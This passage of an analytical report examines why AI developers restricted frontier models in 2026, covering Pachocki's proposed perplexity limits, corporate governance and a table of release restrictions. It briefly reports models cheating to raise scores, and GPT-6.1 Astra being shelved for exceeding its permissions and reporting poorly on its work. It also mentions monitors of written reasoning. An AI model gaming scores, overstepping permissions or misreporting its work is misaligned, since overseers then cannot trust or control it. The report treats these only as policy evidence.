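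A law could make disclosure compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Unlike Anthropic's promise of evaluators, this is a legal duty. The requirement mainly concerns safety, and the summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so officials may learn about a dangerous internal model while competitors and voters do not. To address power as well, a reporting law could require developers to state how capable their best internal models are and how much those models speed up research.

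### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November, two days before the Axios report, Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to build models beyond a certain level until they could monitor and understand AI better. He had argued in September that no laboratory had solved these problems well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His new proposal would apply to internal models because it limits what companies build as well as what they release. He gave a replacement for today's monitors of models' written reasoning as an example of progress that would justify going further.

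He wanted to base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Perplexity equals e^L, where L, the loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

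The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on test data from OpenAI's internal code. Pachocki wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to solve open mathematical problems. He expected further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, though he did not know what they would be. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) explains that this range was a forecast, not his proposed limit. He did not propose a specific number or starting date for the limit.

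Perplexity is useful because a company can measure it before it knows what a new model can do. But each developer uses different data, so the same score can mean different things at different companies. Models can also become more capable without predicting text any better, for example by reasoning for longer. Rewarding models for successful results can improve them without changing the perplexity measured earlier in training. Axios' report associates this method with models cheating to raise their scores. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore miss some of the progress that most worried employees. Pachocki acknowledged weaknesses like these and proposed combining perplexity with other measurements.

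If every leading company obeyed the limit, it would improve safety by giving researchers time to catch up. The leader could not advance further on the measures the limit covered, while companies behind it still could. But users would gain no control over existing private models, and a company could break the limit in secret. The embedded evaluators, or someone with similar access, would need to check that companies complied.

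Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman backed the idea and added that developers should agree on how to evaluate models and test the arguments for their safety "by the time they are first used". That wording would cover first use by a company's own staff, which may come months before any release. Altman linked the proposal to the voluntary accord on AI safety that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had signed at the White House in September. When Pachocki published the proposal, no other developer had announced it would accept his limits.

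## How ownership and legal form affect release decisions

Whether a developer accepts a limit such as Pachocki's depends on its leaders and on anyone who can overrule them. The developers compared here are a charity, a laboratory financed by a hedge fund, two listed companies whose founders dominate the voting, and two public benefit corporations.

### Who can overrule management

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes more than any of the others. It releases its OLMo language models with their weights, training data and code. Ai2 has no owners and does not depend on selling access, so it loses little revenue by giving the models away.

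Ai2 also works on a much smaller scale. Its largest OLMo models of 2025 had 32 billion parameters, compared with 816 billion for Meta's Muse Spark Open. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million, whereas the computer scientist Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions. Ai2's record therefore doesn't show what a charity would do with a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview.

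The hedge fund High-Flyer was funding DeepSeek when the laboratory published R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had co-founded the fund, so he had no outside investors expecting a return on the model. But the Chinese government can overrule him, as its proposed export licences show.

Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta are both publicly listed, but ordinary shareholders have little power at either. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold roughly half of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each, and Mark Zuckerberg holds more than half of Meta's. He could publish Llama and later keep Meta's best model closed without needing anyone else's vote. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta resisted activist shareholders on children's safety for years before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to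 $18 billion over the issue.

OpenAI's history shows that formal power can fail in practice. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as CEO. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. The OpenAI Foundation can still dismiss the company's directors, but it would have to expect the same reaction.

### Anthropic's founders, trust and shareholders

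Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion from the sale. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another special share, which elects four of the seven directors. Because the founders have a majority of the votes, they in effect choose the other three.

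The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Formally, the directors they elect could outvote the founders' directors on whether to release a model. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. He also thinks the trust looks suited to ordinary corporate governance rather than AI safety.

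Anthropic's directors must weigh profit, the company's stated public purpose, and the interests of people its conduct affects. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives no order of priority among the three, so directors could defend either releasing a model or withholding it. Delaware law lets only shareholders enforce this duty in court, and in a listed company they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A small hospital that wants Mythos 5, or a person who fears it, cannot sue to enforce the duty without that stake.

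Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is publicly known to have blocked a release. A veto can still influence executives who expect someone to use it. Meta's promise that independent directors could review open releases may have affected the extra safety training it gave Muse Spark before publishing the weights, but Meta has not said what part the directors played in that decision. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) argues that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. Anthropic was still a private company when it withheld Mythos Preview, so that decision doesn't show whether the authority would survive a missed target once the company is public.

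### What Anthropic told investors about withheld models

Anthropic's prospectus cites Mythos Preview as a capability the company restricted for safety. It adds that Anthropic chose not to develop "commercially attractive" image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. The Straits Times quotes a warning that the founders' decisions may conflict with the company's "short, medium or long-term financial interests".

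Anthropic's prospectus describes release decisions as judgement calls. The company can't guarantee that it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the prospectus's warning that the company may discover a dangerous ability only after release and have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense".

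Withholding models is expensive for Anthropic because its customers want new ones. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes an early draft of the filing, in which Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier. Anthropic also warned that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with less cautious competitors.

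Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits if the shares fall, so these passages are weak evidence of what Anthropic will do, though better evidence of the costs it expects. In the same document, Anthropic also warns of the danger that supporters of broad distribution emphasise, that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

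### The need to recover training costs

Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and $69.8 billion of that is due within 12 months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. Four such quarters would bring in $67.8 billion, slightly too little to cover those payments, even before staff pay. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it was not about to run out of money, but it needs its sales to keep growing.

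This gives Anthropic a reason to keep its weights private and also a reason to sell access widely. The pressure to sell may help explain why it released Claude Fable 5 only two months after withholding Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* described the launch as a way to make money from Mythos-level abilities without releasing the hacking tools. Fortune (2026) noted that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for its listing. Anthropic said better safeguards allowed it to release the model without giving everyone its hacking abilities, and its tests gave that claim some support.

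Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic eyes IPO despite AI safety warnings* reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, expected that slower releases would not harm the company's revenue growth, because so much capability was already on sale. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra 13 days later. A company can withstand one such delay more easily than a long pause while its competitors continue.

### Duties to shareholders and Gemini 4 Argon

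Google has no charitable mission, yet it restricted the release of Gemini 4 Argon. When it announced the model on 30 September 2026, it limited access to selected cybersecurity workers in its Fairwind programme. According to Xataka (2026), Google planned to extend access to paying customers and to AI Ultra subscribers, who pay at least €100 a month, once Argon had passed more safety tests. Argon was still being evaluated when thezvi reviewed Anthropic's prospectus, which became public in late October.

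A company with a duty to shareholders can still delay selling a product. Alphabet's directors could reasonably decide that a serious attack using Argon would cost more in lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation than a few months of sales would bring in. American courts generally leave such decisions to directors. Google can also wait more easily than Anthropic, which has no advertising business to support it.

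Google had other reasons for caution that week. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two days before the announcement, and Google had joined the White House accord on AI safety the day before. Xataka points out that Google published Argon's test results itself and that restricted access left outsiders few ways to check them. Google's customers are therefore in much the same position as Anthropic's, despite the companies' different legal forms.

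### Dependence on cloud partners

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI helps explain the exclusive licence for GPT-3, and a later contract between them set conditions for OpenAI's open-weight releases. Anthropic depends on several such partners. It has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's. Google and Amazon are also shareholders and sell access to Claude. Their special shares carry no votes, so they can influence Anthropic only through contracts and computing capacity.

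According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure. All four were launch partners of Project Glasswing. Any list of companies that maintain important software or hardware would probably include them, so their selection does not prove favouritism. But Anthropic would have found it difficult to leave out its own suppliers, and no outside body checked the choice.

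Microsoft, Amazon and Google have mixed interests in wide distribution. They earn money when customers use Claude on their clouds, but they also develop competing models. Anthropic warns investors that the three companies might favour their own models when setting prices or allocating computing capacity.

### Copying a model through its answers

Selling access to a model exposes it to distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers. A million 2,000-token answers would cost $100,000 at Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, not counting the questions. The copy would not have all of Fable's abilities, but it could still save the competitor much of the cost of developing them independently.

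A model's answers are more useful for copying it when they show each step of the reasoning. When OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning and listed competitive advantage among its reasons. According to Xataka, OpenAI broke up a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning in the week of Argon's launch and attributed it partly to people linked to Moonshot.

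Preventing distillation can also serve safety, because a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI is dangerous but objects to companies deciding who may work at the frontier. He wrote that Anthropic wrongly assumed "the decision was theirs to make" when it placed a hidden limit on AI research. He wants governments, donors and companies to fund a shared research centre, though he concedes it could not match the largest laboratories' budgets.

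Fear of copying does not explain every restriction. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview but gave early access to Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, all of which develop their own models. If copying had been its main concern, it would have kept the model from other AI developers first. Contracts can forbid distillation, but giving these companies access fits a concern about hacking much better.

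### Does profit drive closure?

A developer's legal form alone does not determine whether it releases model weights. Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI's for-profit company have all published weights, and Google has published those of its smaller Gemma models since 2024. GPT-2 was withheld while OpenAI was a nonprofit with no product to protect.

The evidence suggests that companies tend to withhold the weights of their best models when they earn money by selling access to them. Meta published Llama's weights while advertising funded the work, and became more restrictive after it began selling access. Anthropic gets "substantially all" of its revenue from its AI tools and has never published the weights of a Claude model. DeepSeek and Ai2, which have published weights, had other funding. DeepSeek's came from its hedge fund, and Ai2's came from donors and grants. OpenAI and Google have published weights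 only for models weaker than the best ones they sell.

Wider access to a hosted model is usually more profitable. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much per token as Fable 5, so Anthropic needed to sell two and a half times as many tokens of Fable to earn the same revenue. That would not have been difficult, since about 200 organisations used the restricted model and anyone could use the public one. The higher price therefore probably did not make up for the sales Anthropic gave up in April.

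Restriction can pay in other ways. Paulo Shakarian, a professor at Syracuse University, told Fortune (2026) that the Glasswing approach appeals to companies' chief security officers, who influence large purchases. Wide access also serves companies' interests, and Anthropic's prospectus calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because they persuade their employers to buy Claude. Since companies can profit from either choice, a commercial motive is no more reason to dismiss a company's case for restricting a model than its case for distributing one.

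Legal form seems to matter less than a model's abilities or the company's source of income. Within six months, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each limited a strong model or its hacking functions to selected users. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a trust, OpenAI is controlled by a charitable foundation, and Google belongs to an ordinary listed company. The evidence is limited, because there are only three cases and the companies were watching each other and the same government. The effect of a charitable purpose would be easier to see if two developers had equally dangerous models and only one could afford to delay release.

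### The cases compared

The developer alone decided to restrict release in 13 of the 15 cases in the table, and the US government ordered or requested the other two restrictions. Developers also decided when to relax the limits they had chosen. The stated reason has usually been misuse, and since April 2026 most often hacking, but OpenAI gave commercial reasons for GPT-3 and GPT-4.

The cases differ most in how the restriction affected the company's sales. Keeping weights or methods secret protected sales, while limiting access to a hosted model usually reduced them. OpenAI has kept GPT-3's weights and GPT-4's methods secret for years, whereas Anthropic offered the public most of a Mythos-level model within about two months.

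| What was withheld | Who decided | Legal form | From whom | Stated reason | Commercial interest | What ended the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's full weights, 2019 | OpenAI | Nonprofit, with a capped-profit company from March 2019 | Everyone except research partners | Fake news, impersonation and spam | Publicity; no product to protect | OpenAI published them after nine months |
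| GPT-3's weights, 2020 | OpenAI | Capped-profit company under a nonprofit | Everyone except Microsoft | Revenue, hardware costs and control of misuse | Paid access and Microsoft's licence | Still in place |
| GPT-4's size and training methods, 2023 | OpenAI | Capped-profit company under a nonprofit | The public and competitors | Competition and safety | Slowing competitors | Still in place |
| Muse Spark's weights, April 2026 | Meta | Listed company under its founder's control | Everyone | Safety, security and performance | Paid access | An open version after six months; the stronger Muse Wonder stayed closed |
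| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with a trust | Everyone outside Project Glasswing | Hacking | Lost sales, but publicity and goodwill | Partly ended by Fable 5 in June; security professionals could apply from October |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, April 2026 | OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a foundation | Users without approval | Criminal use of security tools | Small loss, since GPT-5.4 stayed on sale | Still in place for later cyber models, with more users |
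| Fable 5's hacking and biology abilities, June 2026 | Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with a trust | Users without approval | Attacks and biological or chemical weapons | Refusals annoy customers, but the model can go on sale | Partly relaxed as classifiers improved |
| Fable 5's help with frontier AI research, June 2026 | Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with a trust | AI developers | Speeding up less careful developers | Hindering competitors | Secrecy ended after a day; the limit's current status is unclear |
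| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Government | Foreign nationals by order; everyone in practice | National security, after a reported bypass | Lost sales for Anthropic | Anthropic's commitments to the government |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | US government, with OpenAI's agreement | Government and public benefit corporation | All but about 20 approved customers | Hacking | Delayed sales for OpenAI | Public release in July |
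| Model 2, disclosed August 2026 | Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with a trust | Everyone outside the company | An exploratory model not meant for release | Faster research | Still in place |
| GPT-6 Astra's advanced security functions, September 2026 | OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a foundation | All but a small group of testers | Critical hacking ability | Fewer security sales, but the rest of the model can go on sale | No end date or test announced |
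| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a foundation | All customers | Exceeding its permissions and reporting poorly on its work | Lost sales, but less risk of an incident | Never released; GPT-6.2 followed in November |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Google | Subsidiary of a listed company | Everyone outside Fairwind | Further safety tests | Delayed sales, but less risk of an incident | Still under evaluation after late October |
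| OpenAI's mathematics model, October 2026 | OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a foundation | Everyone outside the company | No detailed reason; OpenAI was working towards release | Publicity and a research advantage | No release date announced |
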